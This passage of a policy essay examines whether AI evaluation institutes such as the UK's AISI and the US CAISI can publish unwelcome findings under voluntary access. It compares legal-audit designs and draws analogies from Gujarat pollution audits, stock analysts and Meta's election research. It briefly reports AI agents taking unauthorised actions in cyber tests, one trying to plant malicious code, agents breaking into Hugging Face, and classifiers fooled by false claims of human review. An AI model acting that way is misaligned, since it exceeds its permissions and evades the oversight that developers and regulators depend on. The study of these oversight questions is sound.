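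Hurel and colleagues rated the ability to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. They rated access to evaluation data and results among the least risky overall, although they considered accidental exposure of this material a serious danger. This suggests that a company has stronger security reasons to protect the model itself than to keep a conclusion about it secret. However, the ratings cover what an evaluator can see, so they do not settle what an institute may safely publish.

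Anthropic's 2025 account shows that security may justify delaying publication without justifying withholding a finding permanently. The company told the public that false claims of human review had fooled its classifiers and that it had patched the weakness. Trade secrets can last longer, because a training method may stay valuable for years. Disputes over redaction often depend on whether the material is a security weakness or a trade secret.

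The British government also keeps some details of access confidential. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and said AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

That secrecy makes private advice hard to judge. According to Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May that AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. If ministers will not say whether AISI saw a model, the public cannot tell whether AISI missed the problem, warned the company in vain, or never had access.

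### The British government's position in October 2026

In September 2026 AISI lost access when Anthropic did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The reason had little to do with AISI's standing among developers. Weeks earlier AISI had published an unwelcome finding that the previous version, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI recorded during cyber tests. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

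There is no public evidence that the report caused the refusal, although the sequence looks like retaliation. Another explanation soon emerged. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said this was because the companies were American.

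The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the administration had dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that the interruption lasted 17 days and concluded that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted. A British law might not have prevented the interruption, since Anthropic would then have had to choose which government to disobey.

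On 12 October, the day after the first report of the reversal, the AI minister set out the government's approach at Imperial College London. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) began with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but the state could not enforce them, so they achieved little. The minister said that when technology changes "the balance of power in society", government must protect those who lose out. Britain would build machines that leave people in charge. It would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". It would also rely on scientific expertise and institutions such as AISI.

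The comparison supports only half of the government's approach. The inspectors of 1833 supplied the expertise to enforce existing laws. AISI has the expertise, but no law obliges a developer to let it test a model.

Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, reported that the minister also called frontier AI "a question of democratic power". The measures announced that day dealt mostly with security. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to strengthen protections for essential services. They would look at the risk of AI systems evading human oversight, and at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to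 respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government also promised to support AI verification, which checks companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

Those plans could strengthen human oversight, but the announcement contained no comparable measure on chatbots' influence over their users and did not give AISI a right to test models. The government's position may change. Days before the speech, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

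### Findings that have no patch

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described faults that they could repair. Neither company mentioned a test of how its chatbot affects users' opinions or habits, and such findings are much less suited to private reporting.

If AISI privately told a company that its chatbot was shifting users' political views, engineers might retrain the model to reduce the shift, but they could not work out from the data how much influence over voters is acceptable. Voters, political parties and Parliament all have a stake in that decision, but a private report leaves it to a company that may profit from the conversations.

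Delaying publication of an open security hole helps protect users by keeping attackers from learning about it. When a chatbot is shifting its users' opinions, however, delay keeps those users uninformed, and the shift continues while the company considers what to do. Users who know about it can discount the chatbot's arguments or get their news elsewhere, so publication is part of the remedy.

The reasons for confidentiality are weaker here too. An institute can report how many people changed their minds without revealing how the company trained the model. It could leave out the most persuasive wording if it feared that propagandists would copy it.

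Some effects on users have technical fixes. A developer can train a chatbot to flatter people less, and might do so sooner after a private conversation than during a public dispute. Private reports can also help when a company's staff are losing track of what its agents do, because the company can change its own procedures. The argument for cooperation therefore applies to much of human oversight and part of human influence. It is weakest where the remedy would lose the company customers, or where people outside the company ought to choose the remedy.

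Security researchers often report a flaw to the company first and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days. Hurel and colleagues think evaluators and developers could formalise this practice, called coordinated disclosure, for AI. An institute could use the same deadline for a finding about human influence, giving the company time to respond without letting it postpone publication indefinitely. But under voluntary access the developer would have to accept the deadline before testing began, and it could refuse for the studies where the deadline mattered most.

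## The case for legal powers held by a body separate from the institutes

A law could set a publication deadline that developers had no right to refuse. Supporters of the third position want a separate body to hold such powers while AISI and CAISI continue to test models by agreement.

### The British debate

In *Guardrails for growth*, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised recommendations to fill the gap in legal powers over model access. They also wanted the government to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation behind AISI's work. They said researchers should inform the choice of which risks society accepts, but the choice itself "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

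The MPs' list of gaps separates two powers that people often lump together: a right to see a model and a power to restrict or halt its launch. Only the right to see the model would weaken a developer's hold over an institute. A power to stop launches produces no information and gives developers a strong reason to guard what they say. Parliament could grant the right of access without the power to stop launches. The MPs also listed weak protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who could safely speak to a regulator could tell it what to demand.

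MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began their hearings on 13 October by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). They then heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials. They agreed their report, the first of a series, four weeks later.

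The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had already called for a new body in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. It found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that none coordinates the others, which leaves gaps where people get no redress. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain. It was mainly concerned with equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, and its examples included sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. A body built around those concerns would cover much more than weapons and hacking, though it might still overlook a chatbot that shifts its users' political views.

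Ministers have not committed to any of this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The minister denied sending Cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before.

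The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went a little further on 30 November, when he gave MPs four principles for AI, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). One was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks. The principle did not specify who would choose the experts or whether developers would have to let them in.

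### Who should hold the power

The simplest design gives the legal powers to the institutes themselves, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2024, so that the people who know which tests matter write the demands. But a right of access would not reduce political pressure on the institutes. CAISI's staff would still answer to officials who describe the center as industry's point of contact in government.

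The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026, would give CAISI the power to license private organisations to audit the most advanced models twice a year. CAISI would supervise these auditors but would still need developers' permission to run its own tests. Kalkar and colleagues argue that whoever approves evaluators should not also carry out evaluations, because doing both creates a conflict of interest.

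Under the second design, a separate regulator holds the power. It has no voluntary access to lose, so it can publish an unwelcome finding of its own without weighing the next model against it. Whether it also makes the institute bolder depends on how much it may pass on. Take the earlier example, in which an institute would lose access worth 4, the chance of retaliation is 0.3, and the unwelcome finding is worth 1. Let r be the share of the lost access that the regulator can recover by law, and s the share of that material it may give to the institute. The expected loss from publishing is

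0.3 × 4 × (1 − r × s).

If r is 0.9 and the law forbids the regulator from sharing anything it obtains, the expected loss is still 1.2 and the institute does not publish. If the regulator may share a fifth of what it obtains, the loss falls to 0.984 and the institute narrowly decides to publish. A regulator can therefore change the institute's decision without sharing everything, but not if it can share nothing.

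A British regulator would probably recover less of the lost access than an American one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies beyond Britain's legal reach. Britain's main leverage over these companies is that they want British customers, and a company could respond to an unwelcome demand by delaying its launch in Britain. If the law could recover only half of the lost access, the regulator would have to share more than a third of it before the institute published.

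The other two designs rely on private organisations. In one, the state licenses verifiers, and developers may choose to hire them. In the other, the law requires developers to undergo audits. American lawmakers have tried both, and some bills combine licences with mandatory audits.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers take part? | Who approves verifiers | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
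| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency | Risks of AI systems in general |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection | Risks and harms for which the state sets standards |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | State attorney general | Whatever the verifier chooses |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Not specified | Catastrophic risks |
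| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Department of Commerce | Catastrophic risks |

California's law shows that licensing verifiers achieves little on its own. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving verifiers, and it must consider whether they are independent of the companies they assess. A verifier may take payment from the company it examines, at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier.

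Approved verifiers must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, changes in their funding and governance, and changes to their original application. The report need not include what they found about a client. A verifier could discover that a chatbot makes its users dependent, tell the company but not the public, and still comply fully with the law.

The law does give developers a reason to hire verifiers, because an audit that meets the state's standards can count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. That reason is weaker for developers who expect a bad result, since they would be paying for a document that could help the other side and might prefer no audit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of auditors with standards for independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reported, but a register does not create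 demand for audits.

Illinois law requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, and the auditors must be competent and financially independent of AI companies. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require checks every six months by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Under either measure, a company could not avoid an unwelcome finding by declining to be examined.

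### Compulsory audits of catastrophic risks

The laws and bills that compel developers cover catastrophic risks, and those that allow other subjects are voluntary. A study of how a chatbot affects its users' opinions could therefore fall within California's scheme, but nobody would have to commission it. The study would probably fall outside the Illinois scheme, which requires an audit.

Definitions of catastrophe can be very narrow. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or loss of control over a model. The event would have to be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore report agents that evade their operators if the possible consequences were bad enough. The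 bill would probably not cover a chatbot that moved a million voters by two points, because it would kill nobody and the damage would be hard to price.

The same gap applies to less dramatic failures of oversight. If an auditor finds that a developer's engineers routinely approve code written by AI agents without understanding it, and the code runs the company's billing system, the finding may fall outside a report about mass casualties.

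Kalkar and colleagues object that the narrow focus lets developers' priorities set the agenda. They would instead choose which systems need independent checks based on how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people the system affects, how vulnerable those people are, and whether they can contest its decisions. A popular chatbot would rank high on the number of people affected. But Kalkar and colleagues also want legislators, not verifiers, to choose which risks call for intervention, so if legislators chose only catastrophic risks, a verifier worried about persuasion could not add that risk.

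### Protecting the report

A right to examine a model is of limited use if the developer controls what happens to the results. Kalkar and colleagues designed their scheme for private verifiers, but most of it would suit a public body too. A study of whether a chatbot changes people's political views shows how the scheme would work.

1. Before testing, the verifier writes down its question, its methods, the version of the chatbot and the evidence it needs, such as samples of conversations. It must record and justify later changes, and its report must separate planned tests from exploratory ones.
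2. The company objects to handing over the conversations and has to propose an alternative, such as summaries. If the two sides cannot agree, an impartial arbitrator makes a binding decision.
3. If the verifier still lacks what it needs, it reports which questions it could not answer and why. "Insufficient evidence" counts as a valid result.
4. If the verifier finds a problem, the company may fix it or dispute the finding, and a separate panel of experts can examine the dispute. Anything they fail to resolve stays visible in the record.

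The third step would stop a company from obtaining a clean result by withholding data from the verifier, but it might not stop the company from withholding the data. A developer that expects the headline "chatbot shifts votes" might prefer a finding of "insufficient evidence". The rule would change its behaviour only if customers, insurers or regulators treated that finding as a bad sign.

An auditor with official standing can still fail to get good data. Kalkar and colleagues cite a case in Michigan, where the state's auditor general sought information about an algorithm that the unemployment agency used. The agency depended on an outside software company for the data and failed to supply credible and complete records in time, which impeded later audits. They conclude that laws should require the original developers to share information, as well as the organisations that use their systems.

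Verifiers would share results in tiers. The company and the body that oversees verifiers would get the full report, including confidential material, and a regulator or court would get it too if the company had to correct something. A business that uses the model would get the findings relevant to its own use. Standard-setters and policymakers would get anonymized patterns across many tests. The public would get those patterns and a statement on each evaluation, which would have to cover what the verifier tested, the overall result and the limitations.

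Whether the public learns of an unwelcome finding depends almost entirely on that public statement. "The system met most criteria, with some limitations relating to user influence" might satisfy a badly drafted template. A template that required the size of each adverse effect would make such evasion much harder. The tiers protect trade secrets well, but they also provide a respectable way to keep an embarrassing result from the public, by putting it in the full report that only officials can read.

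The last part of the scheme is a common fund, financed by compulsory fees from developers. An administrator the developers did not control would choose the verifier and pay it for completing stages of work, whatever the result. A company could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but it could not pick a friendlier one. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto. These rules would deal with verifiers' temptation to please a paying client, which California's law leaves largely in place.

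Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would gain from a market that the law funds. They acknowledge that many of the bodies their scheme needs do not yet exist.

### Goodwill between developers and institutes

Opponents of legal powers worry most about losing what developers now give voluntarily. In May 2026 a minister praised AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models (Hansard). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but described it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

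Developers may mind a law less than this objection implies. Burnham told MPs that some people in the leading companies had said governments needed to intervene. Anthropic's draft bill also suggests that a company would accept legal requirements on subjects it helps to choose. The bill is much weaker evidence of how a company would react if a regulator asked why its chatbot's users find it hard to stop using it.

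Keeping the powers in a separate body is meant to preserve goodwill, because developers' engineers can talk frankly to AISI while their lawyers deal with the regulator. This works only if the engineers believe their remarks will not reach the regulator. A legal barrier between AISI and the regulator would reassure them, but then the regulator would not learn what they had told AISI. AISI could be allowed to tell the regulator which subjects to ask about without handing over the evidence, but developers would soon notice that the regulator's questions tended to follow their conversations with AISI.

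Sharing in the other direction is easier to allow, because the regulator could give AISI what it has obtained without betraying any engineer's confidence. A law could permit this while still mostly preventing AISI from sharing information with the regulator.

### Too few experts

A second body would need skilled evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified people as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and contractors. In compulsory audits, auditors whom the law calls independent could therefore be examining their former colleagues. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators.

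Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has hired leading technical people on lower salaries than companies pay, which is some reassurance that a regulator could too. But some of them probably came for early access to the newest models, which a regulator writing legal demands might not offer. If the regulator did attract such people, AISI could have fewer of them.

The shortage also creates conflicts of interest in senior posts. In the same September letter, Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford had earlier advised the prime minister on AI. Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made of it. A new regulator recruiting from the same small circle would face similar questions and would need rules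 on outside jobs from the start.

Audits may also be too slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a yearly audit would happen once every six releases and a twice-yearly audit once every three. An institute with access to models before launch can examine them sooner, which is a good reason to keep it even where audits are compulsory. AISI could also advise the regulator on what to measure, and the regulator could obtain the data. The regulator would then need fewer staff, but developers might start to see AISI as part of enforcement.

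### Duties of secrecy

Laws that let officials demand confidential documents usually limit what those officials may publish. An institute that tests a public chatbot with its own volunteers can report whatever it finds, but a regulator that got the same result from the company's files might have to keep it secret. With legal powers, the state could therefore learn more about how AI influences people while the public learns nothing more.

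This is a more serious objection than the shortage of staff, which time and money can ease. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection proprietary information needs during an evaluation. Too little would deter companies from sharing information, and too much would let them suppress findings. They would require verifiers to keep secrets confidential or lose their licences, but would not let companies use secrecy to withhold necessary evidence or suppress important findings.

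California's law contains a modest safeguard that others could copy. Verifiers may redact their annual reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under a similar rule for findings, readers would at least know that something was missing, and a court or a parliamentary committee could later ask to see the full version.

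Some facts about model testing need hardly any secrecy. In 2024 a Commons committee asked the government which models AISI had tested, what it had found in summary, whether any developer had declined to make changes, and which models it had been unable to obtain, as Computer Weekly reported. A regulator with a legal duty to publish this information every year would make refusals public without revealing training methods or ways around safeguards.

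## Evidence from other fields on dependence and honest reporting

The case for legal powers assumes that an institute reports differently when it depends on the company it examines. Nobody has tested this on AISI or CAISI. Governments have set up few such institutes, and no researcher could randomly give half of them a legal right of access. But researchers have studied three groups outside government that depend on the companies they examine: pollution auditors paid by the plants they inspect, stock analysts who get information from company managers, and academics who get data from social media companies.

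### Pollution auditors and the plants that pay them

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and losing its water and electricity. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

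*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, despite these rules, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

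Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something different at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings;
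- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the experiment the engineers checked some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

Auditors chosen by the plants they audited reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit on particles from boiler chimneys, but engineers found that 59% exceeded it. A large share of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

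| Arrangement | Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | Engineers' particle readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor and a pool paid | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

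Pollution also fell in the plants with assigned auditors. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower, though only 0.11 to 0.14 lower when the researchers capped a few extreme readings. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for gross violations, so these plants risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

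An auditor in Gujarat faced much the same choice as the institute in the earlier model of the decision to publish, since an honest report could lose the auditor the next contract. The experiment shows that qualified professionals will misreport on a large scale under this kind of pressure, and that changing the arrangement can largely stop the misreporting. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. They expected the changes to work best together.

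Governments fund AISI and CAISI, which gives them one of the four parts. They lack the other three. Outsiders can rarely repeat a test on an unreleased model to check whether the institute reported it accurately.

The auditors wrote down false numbers, which an engineer with the right instrument could expose. Critics fear that the institutes will instead not run some studies at all, which no repeat measurement would reveal. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much legal access would change an institute's reports.

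The experiment is more directly relevant to compulsory audits of AI companies than to voluntary access. Gujarat's law already required plants to be audited and threatened severe penalties, but the reports were still bad because the plants chose and paid the auditors. A law that forced developers to hire auditors of their own choosing could fail in the same way, which supports Kalkar and colleagues' proposal of a common fund for AI verifiers. Better auditing did not reach every plant, however, as roughly three in ten plants in the study submitted no audit each year. Some had closed or were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that did not submit.

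### Stock analysts and access to managers

Stock analysts are closer to AISI's position in that the companies they write about do not pay them but do control information they want. Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' profits and recommend buying or selling their shares. If managers stop returning the calls of an analyst who recommends selling, that analyst's forecasts may get worse.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for signs of this. They could not listen to private conversations, so they measured how accurate each analyst's profit forecasts were relative to other analysts', before and after the analyst issued a recommendation. Analysts who issued more favourable recommendations improved more. The data covered roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock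 analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

The natural explanation for the more accurate forecasts of analysts with favourable opinions is that managers told them more. But studying a company closely may also make an analyst both more confident in it and better at forecasting its profits. Chen and Matsumoto could not assign favourable opinions at random, and forecast accuracy is only indirect evidence of access to managers.

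In 2000 the United States restricted private disclosure through Regulation Fair Disclosure, which aimed to make companies give important information to all investors at the same time (Bilney 2015, *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, a summary of a study with the same title). If managers had rewarded friendly analysts only through private tips, the favouritism should have ended once companies complied.

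Managers continued to favour some analysts in public. Companies hold conference calls to discuss their results, and managers decide which analysts may ask questions. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, examined transcripts of calls held between 2002 and 2005, after the rule, and found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question.

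Everyone on a company's call with analysts hears the answer to a question, but the analyst who asked it may learn more from it. For example, an analyst who has heard from a supplier that the company is cutting its orders can ask the chief executive about unsold stock and combine the answer with what the supplier said, while others on the call hear only a remark about stock. Mike Mayo, a prominent analyst, told a US Senate committee in 2002 that companies could handicap analysts by denying them access to these calls.

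*Playing Favorites* (2025) confirmed Mayew's result and extended it to other countries. For example, eleven analysts covered Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, in April 2007, but the company let only a few take part in that month's call. Those few had given it favourable recommendations. According to the paper, they joked with the chief executive and asked hardly any difficult questions.

Managers also meet analysts at investor conferences hosted by brokerage firms. Markov, Subasi and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Bilney, found that analysts at the host firms still made more accurate and timely forecasts than other analysts after the rule took effect. Access to managers remained valuable even though the law restricted what managers could say in private.

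These studies do not measure how much the ban reduced favouritism. Mayew had no calls from before the ban to compare with later ones, and most of Chen and Matsumoto's study period came before it. The ban also applied to companies across the market at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. Chen and Palmon, in *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, did compare the two periods and found that analysts' recommendations responded more evenly to good and bad news afterwards. But their later period also followed a 2003 settlement between regulators and large investment banks over biased research, so the ban may explain only part of the change.

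The most useful lesson for AI institutes is that favouritism can continue after a ban on private tips. A developer that resented an institute's report could hand over its next model on the date a law required but answer the institute's questions slowly.

A developer would probably take a bigger risk by retaliating against an institute, though, because a company with eleven analysts can ignore one and still talk to ten, while Britain has only one AISI. The studies also concern only how companies treat analysts. In the terms of the earlier model, they suggest that the chance of retaliation is above zero, but they don't show how often it changes what someone publishes.

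### The Facebook and Instagram election study

The closest match to an AI institute studying chatbots' influence is a group of academics who studied how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political views during the 2020 US election. They needed permission from Meta, which owns both platforms, to run their experiments. Meta let them work with its researchers on a planned 17 papers.

In one experiment, some users saw posts in reverse chronological order for three months instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. In another, researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where the lead author worked, reported that these users saw much less political news but their political attitudes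 did not change.

Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, spent more than 500 hours observing the project as its independent rapporteur. He reached a more mixed judgement in his *Science* article "Independence by permission". Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about it in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

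Wagner considered the research rigorous, ethical and trustworthy. The academics took no money from Meta, controlled the analysis and the wording of the papers, and included longtime critics of the company. But he concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics were independent only within limits Meta had set. Times Higher Education reported that some participants agreed, but also stressed how valuable the access had been.

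Meta paid for the study, and its employees handled the raw data, which the academics never held on their own computers. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics test new features of their own, such as a change to the feed that might reduce polarisation. They could study the effects of removing parts of the existing product, but not whether Meta could have built a better one.

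Meta's researchers also influenced the order of publication. They recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds before the other papers, and told Wagner they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects. The first headlines therefore suggested that Facebook had done little harm. Experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals, so Wagner did not conclude that Meta had planned this.

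Another episode is relevant to the claim that willing companies volunteer more than a legal demand would obtain. The academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher told them they could have used a different kind of network data, which another paper in the project was using. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. He could not tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He did find Meta's researchers eager to help with methods.

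Meta could not edit the papers' conclusions but could describe them as it liked. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the results added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone did not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner thought it went beyond the findings. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out but waited after the project's academic leaders protested.

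### The changes to the news feed

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) reported a more serious problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the feed experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment compared the chronological feed with the ordinary one, so these changes altered one side of the comparison while the researchers were measuring it. The feed returned to its previous behaviour in March 2021, according to University College Dublin.

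The original paper found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithm's feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes. They concluded that the changes might explain a considerable part of the original result, but could not say exactly how much because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and covered different dates.

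Journalists had reported on the emergency changes, but the paper did not mention them. Its authors had warned that the results might differ under another ranking system, but they did not tell readers that the system had changed during the experiment. *Science* published the criticism with an editorial saying that Meta's measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

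In *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, critics told researchers from the project that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the measures, and that Meta's control over the data made the findings hard to check. Joshua Tucker, one of the project's two academic leaders, has since written with Jenny Allen about experiments that do not need a platform's help. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) recounts their point that platforms rarely agree to collaborate on experiments.

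The criticism weakens the comparison between feeds, but it does not show that Facebook polarised its users, and the result may still be correct even though it suits the company. Another experiment in the project removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election, so most of it took place before the emergency changes began. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reported no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or political knowledge.

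Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, criticised the project more broadly. They wrote that Meta had to approve every experimental design, which gave the academics less control than Wagner described. They also compared the standards of proof researchers applied to harms and benefits. One paper from the project estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The result was statistically significant by the usual test, but not after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Meta's own researchers had used a looser test when they reported that Facebook improved well-being.

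Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so this does not mean the academics were protecting Meta. The inconsistency is a better reason to question Meta's own studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a more troubling later collaboration, in which four laboratories will receive data on Meta's teenage users but may not ask which posts those teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had already found that 10.5% of the content in the feeds of teenagers with body image problems was close to promoting eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Without data on which posts teenagers saw, the laboratories could not detect that harm, however good their work.

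An AI institute could face the same difficulty. Suppose AISI measures how often a chatbot flatters its users, and the developer reduces the flattery during the test for reasons of its own. AISI would accurately report a low figure, which would be wrong once the developer reversed the change. Writing down its methods in advance, as the academics did, would not stop the developer from changing the product. AISI would need a promise from the developer to report changes, or a way to retest the public version later without warning.

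### Who studies social media, and what they study

The election study was one project, and its academics may have been unusually careful or constrained. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles mentioned any tie.

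Industry ties were most common in research on why people share misinformation, much of it about how individuals respond to false headlines. They were least common in research on how the platforms themselves spread information. This is what one would expect if companies steered researchers towards users' mistakes and away from product design. But in research on mental health and political behaviour, where companies also have much to lose, the share of articles with industry ties was about average.

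Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether ties changed what researchers studied or companies chose researchers who already shared their interests. A company can do the latter without pressuring anyone, by supporting scholars whose honest work happens to suit it. The study also counted distant ties, including funding from a company that the article did not discuss, so the 49% figure is weak evidence of how many articles a company influenced.

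A developer cannot choose AISI's staff in this way, but it could give generous access to a team that studies hacking and little to one that studies how its chatbot changes people's opinions.

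## What evaluators' agreements allow them to publish

Meta could not edit the conclusions of the election papers. Some AI developers have had more power over outside evaluators, including a legal right to stop them publishing. Evaluators grant this right in the contracts they sign in return for access.

The two institutes' agreements with developers are hard to examine. The full text of the American agreements was not public when Haven looked in 2024. Developers have some say over what AISI leaves out of its reports, but that does not show whether a company could block a report altogether. Private evaluators, who deal with the same companies, have described their terms more fully. Their contracts are only a rough guide to what AISI or CAISI may have accepted, because a government can probably bargain harder than a non-profit.

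### Written approval before publication

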